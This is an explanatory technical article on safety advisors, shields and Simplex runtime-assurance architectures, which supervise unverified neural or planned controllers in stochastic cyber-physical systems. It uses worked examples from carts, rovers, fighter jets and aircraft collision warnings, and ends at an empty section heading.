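# Safety advisors for learned and planned controllers: minimising the probability of violating a safety specification

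## What a safety advisor is and what it minimises

A safety advisor is a controller that runs beside another controller and, at every step, supplies the action least likely to lead to a violation of a stated safety requirement. The other controller performs the main task, such as flying a route or tracking a target, and may be a trained neural network, a planning program or a human pilot. Engineers add a safety advisor when they want the other controller's performance but cannot verify in advance how it will behave in every situation. The term comes from the Safe-visor architecture, which Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo described in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021).

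Closely related methods go by other names. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews a large family of them as "safety filters", while *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "run time assurance". Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, call them "shields".

### The control loop

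The loop has four parts. The plant is the physical or simulated system under control, for example a motor or two cars on a road. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as positions and speeds. The primary controller, which is unverified, computes an action to carry out the task. The safety advisor computes the safest available action, and the supervisor selects which of the two actions to apply to the plant.

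At each step, sensors report the plant's state and the primary controller proposes an action. The advisor has its own action for the same state, usually from a table that engineers computed before the system started. The supervisor estimates the probability of a violation if the proposed action goes ahead. If the estimate is within the designer's limit, the supervisor passes the proposal on; otherwise, the plant receives the advisor's action. The plant then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because of wind, sensor noise and other drivers, and the loop repeats.

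In Safe-visor, a rejection lasts only one step, and the supervisor examines the next proposal afresh. In other designs, the backup controller, once engaged, keeps control until some release condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues call these systems "latched".

The supervisor needs only the proposed action from the primary controller, so the controller's inner workings do not matter. Zhong and colleagues designed theirs for controllers whose action in a given state is unknown until the plant reaches that state. If engineers could list the actions beforehand, they might be able to verify the controller directly and do without the supervisor.

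### Replacing, restricting, advising

In Safe-visor, the primary controller proposes an action, and the supervisor replaces it if it is too risky. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this kind of component a post-posed shield. Some replacement schemes use the safe action nearest to the one proposed, so a steering command of 20 degrees might become 14 degrees rather than a full stop.

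Restriction comes earlier in the step than replacement. A preemptive shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues call it, removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and the agent picks freely from the rest. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a pre-shield takes the history so far and returns a set of allowed actions, whereas a post-shield takes the history and a chosen action and returns an action. Replacement therefore works on a finished controller that takes no input from the shield, but restriction requires a controller that can accept a reduced set of actions. A sealed network from an outside supplier may not be able to do this.

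When a human is at the controls, a weaker option is to recommend an action and leave the choice to the person. No supervisor then filters the pilot's commands to the plant, so the advice protects only if someone follows it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 on which the cockpit sounded "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up" to a student pilot who had lost consciousness. The warnings had no effect, and an automatic system on the same aircraft then took over and recovered from the dive.

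### Violation probability and how to minimise it

Finding the safest action requires a model of what each action leads to. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state x and action u, the probabilities T(x′|x,u) of moving to each next state x′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In reinforcement learning, the definition normally also includes a reward for each transition, which a safety advisor does not need.

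A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the whole history. A safety specification states precisely which sequences of states or outputs the designer allows. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples: the level of a water tank should never fall below 1 litre, and a valve, once opened, should stay open for at least three seconds. The first rule concerns a single state at a time, but the second concerns the past, which seems to break the Markov assumption. The standard fix is to add a small memory to the state, here a count of the seconds since the valve opened. Both rules are safety specifications in the technical sense because any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "Arrive eventually" does not qualify, because no finite delay proves that the vehicle will never arrive.

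The problem definition also includes two numbers. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the specification must hold, and the tolerated violation probability η is the highest chance of violating it within those steps that the designer will accept. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, set the task of designing a loop whose violation probability over H steps is at most η. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, require the same bound to hold against any strategy of an opponent that also acts on the plant.

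The largest acceptable η depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues think a small positive value is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of one for cars, because a statistical assessment can miss the rare extreme events that matter most to handle well. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of 10⁻⁹. The examples below use far larger values to keep the arithmetic readable.

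The advisor's calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. Write V(n, x) for the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from state x with n steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to decide:

V(0, x) = 1 if x violates the specification, and 0 otherwise.

A state that already violates the specification keeps the value 1 however many steps remain. For every other state,

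V(n+1, x) = min over u of Σ T(x′|x,u) · V(n, x′), where the sum runs over all next states x′.

For each action, each round multiplies the probability of reaching each possible next state by the lowest risk achievable from there, then adds the products. The smallest total is the new value, and the action that produced it goes into the advisor's table for that state and number of remaining steps. After H rounds the table is complete. The value V(H, x), also written V*(x), is the minimum risk of state x, and no controller of any kind can achieve a lower risk within the model.

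That last claim needs a proof, since a policy that remembers the past or chooses at random might do better. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that neither helps, under mild conditions on the actions and the dynamics. In the finite case, memory does not help because the risk ahead depends only on the present state and the steps left, and randomising only averages the risks of several actions, which cannot give a lower risk than the safest of them. The same recursion holds for plants with continuous states, but it would require a separate minimisation for each of uncountably many states. Engineers therefore compute the table on a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that stands in for the plant.

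### Staying, leaving and the horizon

Suppose a vehicle is in an exposed spot. The action "stay" has a 0.01 chance of a violation at each step and otherwise keeps the vehicle where it is. The action "leave" has a 0.03 chance of a violation once, after which the vehicle is permanently safe.

With one step left, staying has a 0.01 chance of violation and leaving has a 0.03 chance, so the advisor's action is to stay. With two steps left, staying has a 0.01 chance of immediate violation and a 0.99 chance of leading to the one-step problem, whose minimum risk is 0.01, so the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. The same calculation gives each later row of the table from the row above it.

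| Steps left | Risk of staying now | Risk of leaving now | Minimum risk | Advisor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | stay |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.0300 | 0.0199 | stay |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.0300 | 0.0297 | stay |
| 4 | 0.0394 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | leave |
| 5 | 0.0397 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | leave |

The advice reverses when the horizon reaches four steps, even though the vehicle and the spot are unchanged. At that horizon and all longer ones, the minimum risk is 0.03, and delaying departure by one step increases the risk.

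The horizon is therefore part of the safety requirement, and a poorly chosen one can greatly increase the risk of a violation. An advisor that repeatedly looks three steps ahead from the vehicle's current position recommends staying every time. Over 100 steps, a vehicle that follows it has a violation probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.63. An advisor with a horizon of 100 would have left at once, at a risk of 0.03. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the limiting case of an infinite horizon, where the probability of staying safe equals the probability of reaching, without a violation, some region that the plant never leaves. If no such region exists, that probability is zero.

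Zhong and colleagues extended the horizon for as long as the minimum risk of every non-violating state in the finite model stayed within the tolerated probability, η. In the example, η = 0.02 gives a horizon of two steps, because the minimum risk is 0.0199 at two steps and 0.0297 at three. With η = 0.03, the horizon has no limit. The stricter tolerance therefore produces the shorter horizon and the advice to stay, which is the worse advice if the vehicle keeps running after those two steps. The rule makes a guarantee achievable for a stated period but doesn't show the designer whether that period is long enough.

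### Reward, threshold and penalty

A controller built for a task maximises some measure of performance, and its choices can differ from the advisor's in every state.

| Action | Reward | Violation probability | Reward minus λ × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 0.05 | 10 − 0.05λ |
| slow | 6 | 0.01 | 6 − 0.01λ |
| stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A controller that maximises reward chooses to go fast, while the advisor chooses to stop because stopping minimises the probability of violating the safety specification. If a designer sets a limit of η = 0.02 and maximises reward within it, the chosen action is to go slow.

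In the loop described earlier, by contrast, if the primary controller proposes "fast", the supervisor rejects it at η = 0.02 and substitutes the advisor's action, "stop", for a reward of 0. "Slow" would have been permissible, but neither the primary controller nor the advisor proposed it. A preemptive shield with the same limit would have allowed "slow" and "stop", and the primary controller would have chosen "slow".

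The common alternative to a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight λ times the violation probability, and maximise the difference, which is shown in the last column. "Fast" beats "slow" when 4 > 0.04λ, or λ < 100, and "slow" beats "stop" when 6 > 0.01λ, or λ < 600. The best choice is therefore "fast" for λ below 100, "slow" between 100 and 600, and "stop" above 600.

Any λ between 100 and 600 gives the same choice as η = 0.02, but that range depends on how rewards and costs are scaled. If every reward doubles, as it might after a change of currency, the boundaries move to 200 and 1200. A weight of 150, which used to select "slow", then selects "fast", while η = 0.02 selects "slow" in both cases. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in a gridworld with holes, where reducing the cost attached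 to a hole meant that a larger penalty weight was needed to reach similar results. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients, which can make a learned policy overly conservative.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally. A penalty's weight sets the trade-off between performance and the requirement, but it does not directly set the level of compliance, so finding a weight that gives the desired level takes trial and error. In their example, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven full training runs.

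Their strongest argument is that some acceptable choices lie beyond the reach of every weight. The three actions show how. Lower the reward of "slow" from 6 to 1.5 and leave the rest alone. "Slow" now beats "stop" only for λ below 150, and beats "fast" only for λ above 212.5, so no value of λ ever selects it. The penalised choice jumps from "fast" to "stop" at λ = 200. With η = 0.02, "slow" remains the best single action on offer. (A designer willing to toss a weighted coin could do better still, going fast four times in ten and stopping otherwise, for an average reward of 4 at a risk of exactly 0.02. Randomising is useless for minimising risk, but it can help to earn reward under a risk limit.)

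An increase in accepted risk is also easier to notice with a threshold η than with λ. In the original example, cutting λ from 150 to 90 looks like routine tuning, but it raises the violation probability from 0.01 to 0.05. To get the same effect with a threshold, somebody has to write down η = 0.05 and defend it.

Penalties have one advantage over a threshold, which is that they can trade reward for safety beyond the required limit. With a threshold at η = 0.05, the best permitted action is "fast", even if the designer would happily give up 4 units of reward to cut the risk to a fifth of its level. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties where a quantity is a soft preference rather than a requirement, and the collision-warning logic in airliners relies on carefully tuned penalties for reasons related to false alarms. A threshold is better for a requirement that nobody may bargain away, mainly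 because readers can see directly from it what has been promised.

### What the advisor's objective leaves out

The recursion does not include progress on the task. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but that customers would return it, and that early self-driving prototypes would take the motorway exit after failing to merge into traffic. An advisor left in charge would behave this way by design. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this mode of operation "task-terminating" because the fallback steers the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition and the journey ends there. In Safe-visor, therefore, only the unverified controller is responsible for the task.

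The probability of violation also doesn't account for severity. Every violating state has the value 1, whether the breach is a scraped bumper or a head-on crash, so an action with a 0.01 chance of the crash ranks above one with a 0.02 chance of the scrape. Once a violation has occurred, every action has the value 1, so the advisor has no basis for preferring to brake after the first contact. A designer can partly address this with a graded measure. Hsu and colleagues describe safety filters that use a margin, typically the distance to the nearest failure state, and choose actions to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible. A margin distinguishes a near miss from a pass at a safe distance, but it still gives little information about how much harm a collision would do.

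If stopping and turning back are equally safe, the recursion ranks them equally, even when one of them saves the mission. The post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action unless the agent supplies a ranking. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also notes that more than one replacement may be valid when a shield intervenes. A sensible tie-break, such as choosing the safe action closest to the proposal, does not reduce safety, so there is little reason to leave it out.

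Near-ties are more troublesome. With three steps left, the exposed vehicle stays because 0.0297 is less than 0.03. If the true risk of staying were 0.0102 per step rather than 0.01, the three-step total would be 0.0303 and the right action would be to leave. Few models of a physical system are that accurate, but the minimisation treats its probabilities as exact, so even a difference in the fourth decimal place can determine the action.

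### Why keep the two objectives apart

Verification is the main argument for keeping the safety mechanism separate from the primary controller, even though these gaps make a single controller that weighs task and safety together look attractive. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check after each change to the primary controller. This may determine whether a neural network that its developers retrain every few weeks can be certified at all.

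Separation also spares the designer from writing safety into a reward function. Zhong and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds for controllers trained by any method, including for tasks where a good reward function is hard to write. Separation is also useful because the safety specification usually stays the same when the task changes. For example, a delivery drone gets new routes every day but follows the same rule about staying clear of buildings.

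Hsu and colleagues show that a safety filter causes no loss of performance in an ideal case, where safety means avoiding failure under every disturbance within stated bounds and the filter overrides only actions from which safety could no longer be assured. The best task controller acting through such a filter performs as well as the best controller designed jointly for safety and the task. The three actions illustrate why the controller has to take the filter into account. A reward maximiser that ignores the supervisor proposes "fast" and ends up with "stop". One optimised with the supervisor in place proposes "slow" and earns 6, because proposing "fast" would earn 0.

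Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that computing a perfect filter is intractable for most robots of practical interest. Their result also concerns worst-case safety, not a tolerated probability of violation that successive actions gradually use up. Real filters override the primary controller more than necessary, and their interventions have side effects. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a shield which waits until the last safe moment can make the plant oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the primary controller pushes outwards and the shield pushes back. Adding a safety filter does not excuse a poor primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues intend run time assurance to supplement, not replace, the confidence engineers already have in that controller.

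## Backup controllers in Simplex and in fighter aircraft

Engineers separated safety from performance in this way long before anyone used the term "safety advisor". The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining a high-performance subsystem with a high-assurance one, so that the whole system has the features of the first and the safety of the second. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1994, when Sha and others proposed it for trying out newly designed controllers on safety-critical plants.

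In Simplex, the high-performance controller is the primary controller, the decision module is the supervisor, and the high-assurance controller is the backup. Engineers keep the backup simple enough to verify.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the logic with a sorting program. An unverifiable fast program runs beside a slow, verified one. A small trusted routine checks whether the fast program's output is sorted, and the system uses the slow program's result if the check fails or the fast program runs late. A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The supervisor can still work out whether the plant would remain stable under the backup after the command, and if so, it gives the command "the benefit of doubt" and accepts it.

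Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

### The switching test

A supervisor that waits for a violation acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The supervisor therefore needs to identify the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as the states from which every later state is admissible if the backup takes over.

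The classical way to find such a region is to use a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number. This number is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the backup is in control, so a plant that starts with V below some value c stays below c. If all the states with V below c also respect the safety specification and the limits of the motors, they form a recovery region.

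Take a cart on a rail that must stay within 1 metre of the centre. Its position is p metres and its velocity is v metres per second. The backup applies an acceleration of −p − 2v. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V(p, v) = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v².

When the backup is in control, V changes at the rate −(p² + v²), which is negative unless the cart is at rest in the centre. V < 1 describes an ellipse in the plane of positions and velocities, and 1 is the largest value for which the ellipse fits inside the 1-metre limit. Inside the ellipse, the backup never needs an acceleration above 3 m/s², so the motor must be able to deliver that.

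Every 0.1 seconds, the supervisor predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed acceleration. It accepts the acceleration if V is below 1 at the predicted state. Suppose the cart is 0.5 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, which gives V = 0.75.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next position (m) | Next velocity (m/s) | Next V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, proposed | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.11 | reject |
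| 0, proposed | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | accept |
| −1.5, from the backup | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.69 | applied after a rejection |

The supervisor rejects the first proposal because the cart would be moving outwards too fast, even though it would be only 0.56 metres from the centre. A supervisor that checked only the current state would have accepted the proposal, since 0.75 is below 1.

Real plants have more state variables, but the method is the same. If the plant under the backup controller follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax, engineers choose a positive definite matrix Q, solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for the matrix P, and use V(x) = xᵀPx. In the cart example, Q is the identity matrix.

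The ellipse covers only part of the true recovery region. From the rejected state, at 0.56 metres and 0.70 m/s, the backup would have let the cart drift out to about 0.72 metres and then brought it back, so the supervisor took control unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) treat this conservatism as the main practical weakness of Simplex, since an underestimated region makes the supervisor switch too early.

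### Larger regions and simpler backups

Reachability analysis can add many of the safe states outside the ellipse to the recovery region. It computes all the states that a plant could reach from a given starting set over a given time. For the cart, it would show that the backup's path from the rejected state stays within 1 metre and later enters the ellipse, so that state can be added to the recovery region. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines analysis done in advance with reachability computed while the plant runs. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the verifiable region was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach.

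The drawback is that reachable sets are hard to compute. Those of nonlinear plants have curved boundaries, so software encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess builds up from step to step. The predicted set may then touch an obstacle that the plant would miss. If the computation takes longer than one control period, the supervisor has no result when it needs one.

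Jäger and colleagues do the heaviest computation at the design stage. They control a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. They divide the possible curvatures of the path into ranges and the robot's possible states into small cells. For each cell and range, they compute whether the backup returns the robot to a central ellipse without crossing the 1-metre limit. During operation, the supervisor estimates the curvature ahead, keeps only the cells that are safe for every relevant range, and checks whether the predicted next state lies in one of them. The robot has more than one backup, each with different settings, and the supervisor accepts a command if any of them could recover from it.

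In the experiments, the robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the supervisor also shielded a neural network trained to imitate another controller. The supervisor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. The design depends on reliable knowledge of the path ahead. Predicting a single step was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the design, but the researchers needed a more detailed simulator to find how far ahead the supervisor must predict when the robot's behaviour departs from those equations.

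The backup's job also changed in some designs that use reachability. Zhong and colleagues describe the original Simplex architecture as having two parallel controllers for the same task and a supervisor that decides which one to use. Some later designs instead pair a mission controller with one that mainly looks after safety. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), for example, describes a small autonomous car that switches controllers whenever its reachable set meets an obstacle or the reachable set of another car. The backup controller is optimised to avoid collisions and does not have to finish the race.

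This makes the backup much easier to build. A controller that only has to stop a rover needs a brake and a distance estimate, whereas a second controller for the whole task would need its own navigation. However, the task makes little or no progress while the backup is in control. The 777's secondary controller can keep flying the aircraft, so the older arrangement is still preferable where the system cannot stop and a proven second controller exists.

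### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16 system that rescued the unconscious student pilot in May 2016 is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in the autumn of 2014. The primary controller is the pilot, whom engineers cannot verify the way they verify software.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots. The aircraft then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. It completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance the aircraft would have fallen in under three and a half seconds at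 the dive's average rate of more than 900 feet per second.

Auto GCAS acts as a safety advisor, since its escape manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up, does nothing for the training exercise. Engineers chose this manoeuvre in advance, so the system does not search for the lowest-risk action.

Knowing the backup manoeuvre in advance also simplifies the test for when to switch to it. Hobbs and colleagues describe "implicit" designs for plants whose recovery region is hard to map but whose backup action is known, such as a car's emergency braking. The software predicts where the backup would take the plant from its present state and checks that the path ends in a set of states already known to be safe. For a diving aircraft, it would check whether a roll and pull-up would still clear the terrain.

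Such a system must also leave the pilot alone whenever it can. Hobbs and colleagues write that any run time assurance mechanism must first enforce the safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the applied command as close as possible to the one requested. In a fighter, this second aim is a strong reason to trigger late, because pilots sometimes fly low or dive on purpose, and a system that took over at every steep descent would interfere with the mission. However, a late trigger leaves little room for errors in the aircraft's position or in the predicted pull-up.

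The 2016 recovery is strong evidence for taking control automatically, because radio calls and cockpit warnings had both failed. However, one rescue cannot show how often the system interrupts a pilot who has the situation under control, which affects whether pilots will accept the system.

Hobbs and colleagues say that the same arrangement lets developers test new control algorithms on real hardware without giving up safety, and that it offers a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers. They list applications in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and manipulator arms.

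### Returning control and retraining the network

In the early Simplex designs, a rejected primary controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This wastes a neural network that makes one bad proposal but may perform excellently for the rest of the journey. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain it while the backup is in control.

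One of their test plants is a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. Its backup controller brakes, turns to a safe heading and moves off. The rover's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its maximum deceleration. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², that is 0.2 metres. The supervisor adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres for the gaps between sensors. At top speed, it therefore switches to the backup if the next state would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps, and it keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

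While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not sent to the plant. The software simulates each action for one step, gives it a reward of −20,000 if it would take the plant out of the recovery region, and updates the network. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup before and after these updates, using the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these updates. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, and 8 failures in 1,000 still justify keeping the backup.

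Their second plant is a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. The backup here is weak because it can only switch off the pump and cannot take back an excessive dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues compared two ways to train a network when it proposes an unrecoverable action. The first replaced the action with the backup's action and trained the network on the replacement. The second recorded the bad action itself, with a penalty, and then ended the run safely. Networks trained by the first method proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps, and those trained by the second did so in none. The first method never trains the network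 on the consequences of its own bad actions, so it does little to discourage them. In the second, the penalty only guides learning and the supervisor still blocks the action, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the penalty's weight.

### A backup that nobody has verified

For many plants, the verified backup is the hardest part to obtain. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses an unverified backup and checks its plans while the plant runs. At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that should keep the plant safe forever, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. The supervisor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the supervisor stores it and applies its first command, which is the one the primary controller proposed. If it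 is unsafe or the check runs late, the supervisor applies the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The safety proof is by induction. The plant starts with a safe stored sequence, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so there is always a safe one to follow. The backup can therefore be wrong at any step without causing a violation. Safety depends entirely on the supervisor and its model of the plant.

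Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying across a circle towards one another. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which its developers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks alone were in control. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the minimum separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex, which therefore diverted the aircraft much less.

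With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of half a foot is reassuring only if the simulation matches the real aircraft almost perfectly, and the supervisor's simulation in these flights did not include disturbances. The simulation's speed is also a concern. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor handling fifteen in turn would simulate less than four seconds of each aircraft's flight per second of computing. When checks run late, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plan, but they stop making progress towards their destinations.

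### The 2026 experiments on hardware

Faults in the computer can defeat any of these designs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex protects the plant only from faults in the primary controller. If both controllers share an operating system and it crashes, the backup fails as well. Nesti and colleagues therefore use a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, while the other runs the supervisor and the backup and handles the sensors and motors. The supervisor switches to the backup when the plant's state looks dangerous or, in their first experiment, when the network's output arrives late.

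That experiment uses a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The state consists of two angles and their speeds, and the primary controller is a network with 769 parameters. The supervisor applies the ellipse test every 2 milliseconds. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when that value falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the backup brought it back. The round trip between the two virtual machines, including the network's computation, took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

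The supervisor checks the pendulum's current state rather than its predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and the ellipse was much smaller than the true recovery region, and they saw no failures caused by the omission. They also sampled the edge of the ellipse in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed. These results are encouraging, but the system they tested has a weaker guarantee than the theory provides.

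For their second plant, a rover in a corridor about 20 metres long, the supervisor uses laser distance measurements instead of an ellipse to define three zones around the rover. The backup caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stops the rover in the innermost zone until a human operator approves a restart. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within the 100-millisecond measuring period. In a simulated cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s, the rover weaved between the walls, but the speed caps slowed it and it finished the course without a collision.

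The team set the zones by experiment because wheel slip on the floor was hard to model. They kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused constant stops in a corridor only two metres wide. These tests show that the switching works on real hardware under a few chosen faults, but there were too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Bounded disturbances and a yes-or-no test

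The ellipse test either accepts or rejects a proposal, and acceptance guarantees safety only if the designer knows the worst that can happen in one step. Suppose gusts can change the cart's velocity by up to 0.05 m/s per step. If the proposed acceleration is zero, the supervisor tests the worst case, in which the velocity reaches 0.55 m/s and V = 0.91, and still accepts the proposal. With gusts of up to 0.15 m/s, V could reach 1.02, so the supervisor rejects it. The guarantee holds as long as the backup can also keep the cart inside the ellipse against the same gusts.

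Other versions of Simplex relax the assumptions about the model. Zhong and colleagues list variants for uncertain dynamics and for bounded delays in a network connection. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, deals with physical failures, which can change how the plant behaves and make the original backup unsuitable. These designs still assume that the disturbance or error is bounded.

Much real noise has no limit. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, a very large one is always possible, so every action in every state has some chance of pushing the cart past 1 metre, and no action passes a test that demands certainty. A designer can set a cut-off for the proof, say at five standard deviations. The probability of an outward gust beyond that is about 1 in 3.5 million per step. At ten steps per second, the chance of at least one such gust in an hour is about 1%. The gust may do no harm,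 but the proof doesn't cover what happens after it.

A yes-or-no test also discards information that matters when the plant is noisy. It treats V = 0.99 and V = 0.01 alike, although the next gust is far more likely to push the cart out of the ellipse from the first state. If every available action fails the test, the test does not rank them, and V itself is not a probability of violation. Phan and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic model checker could replace simulation for random plants when deciding whether to return control, but warn that this may take a lot of computation.

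Zhong and colleagues developed Safe-visor for stochastic plants because the earlier designs they reviewed handled only deterministic plants or plants with bounded disturbances. Its supervisor checks whether each command keeps the probability of violating the safety specification within the tolerated limit.

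## Aircraft collision warnings: safety weighed against false alarms

Aircraft collision avoidance also involves uncertainty without a firm limit, because nobody can predict exactly how two aircraft and their pilots will move over the next half-minute. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airliner version tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The pilot is the primary controller and ACAS X is the advisor. There is no supervisor, so the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

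ACAS X also has a different objective from a pure safety advisor. It minimises an expected total penalty, with by far the largest penalty for a near-collision and a small one for every alert.

### The older system and its false alarms

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners worldwide must carry. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people and persuaded the US Congress that aircraft needed such a system (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012).

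TCAS II extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the lowest vertical speed that gives enough separation. Many hand-written rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed.

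The rules did not cover every case. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS II advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the second crew's advisory, from descend to climb, would have prevented the collision.

False alarms are a far more common problem. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the risk for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, so nearly all alerts concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US recordings occurred during normal operations.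 About half came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically under a standard visual procedure. Engineers found the rules hard to change, and the few revisions in TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years.

### The model and its costs

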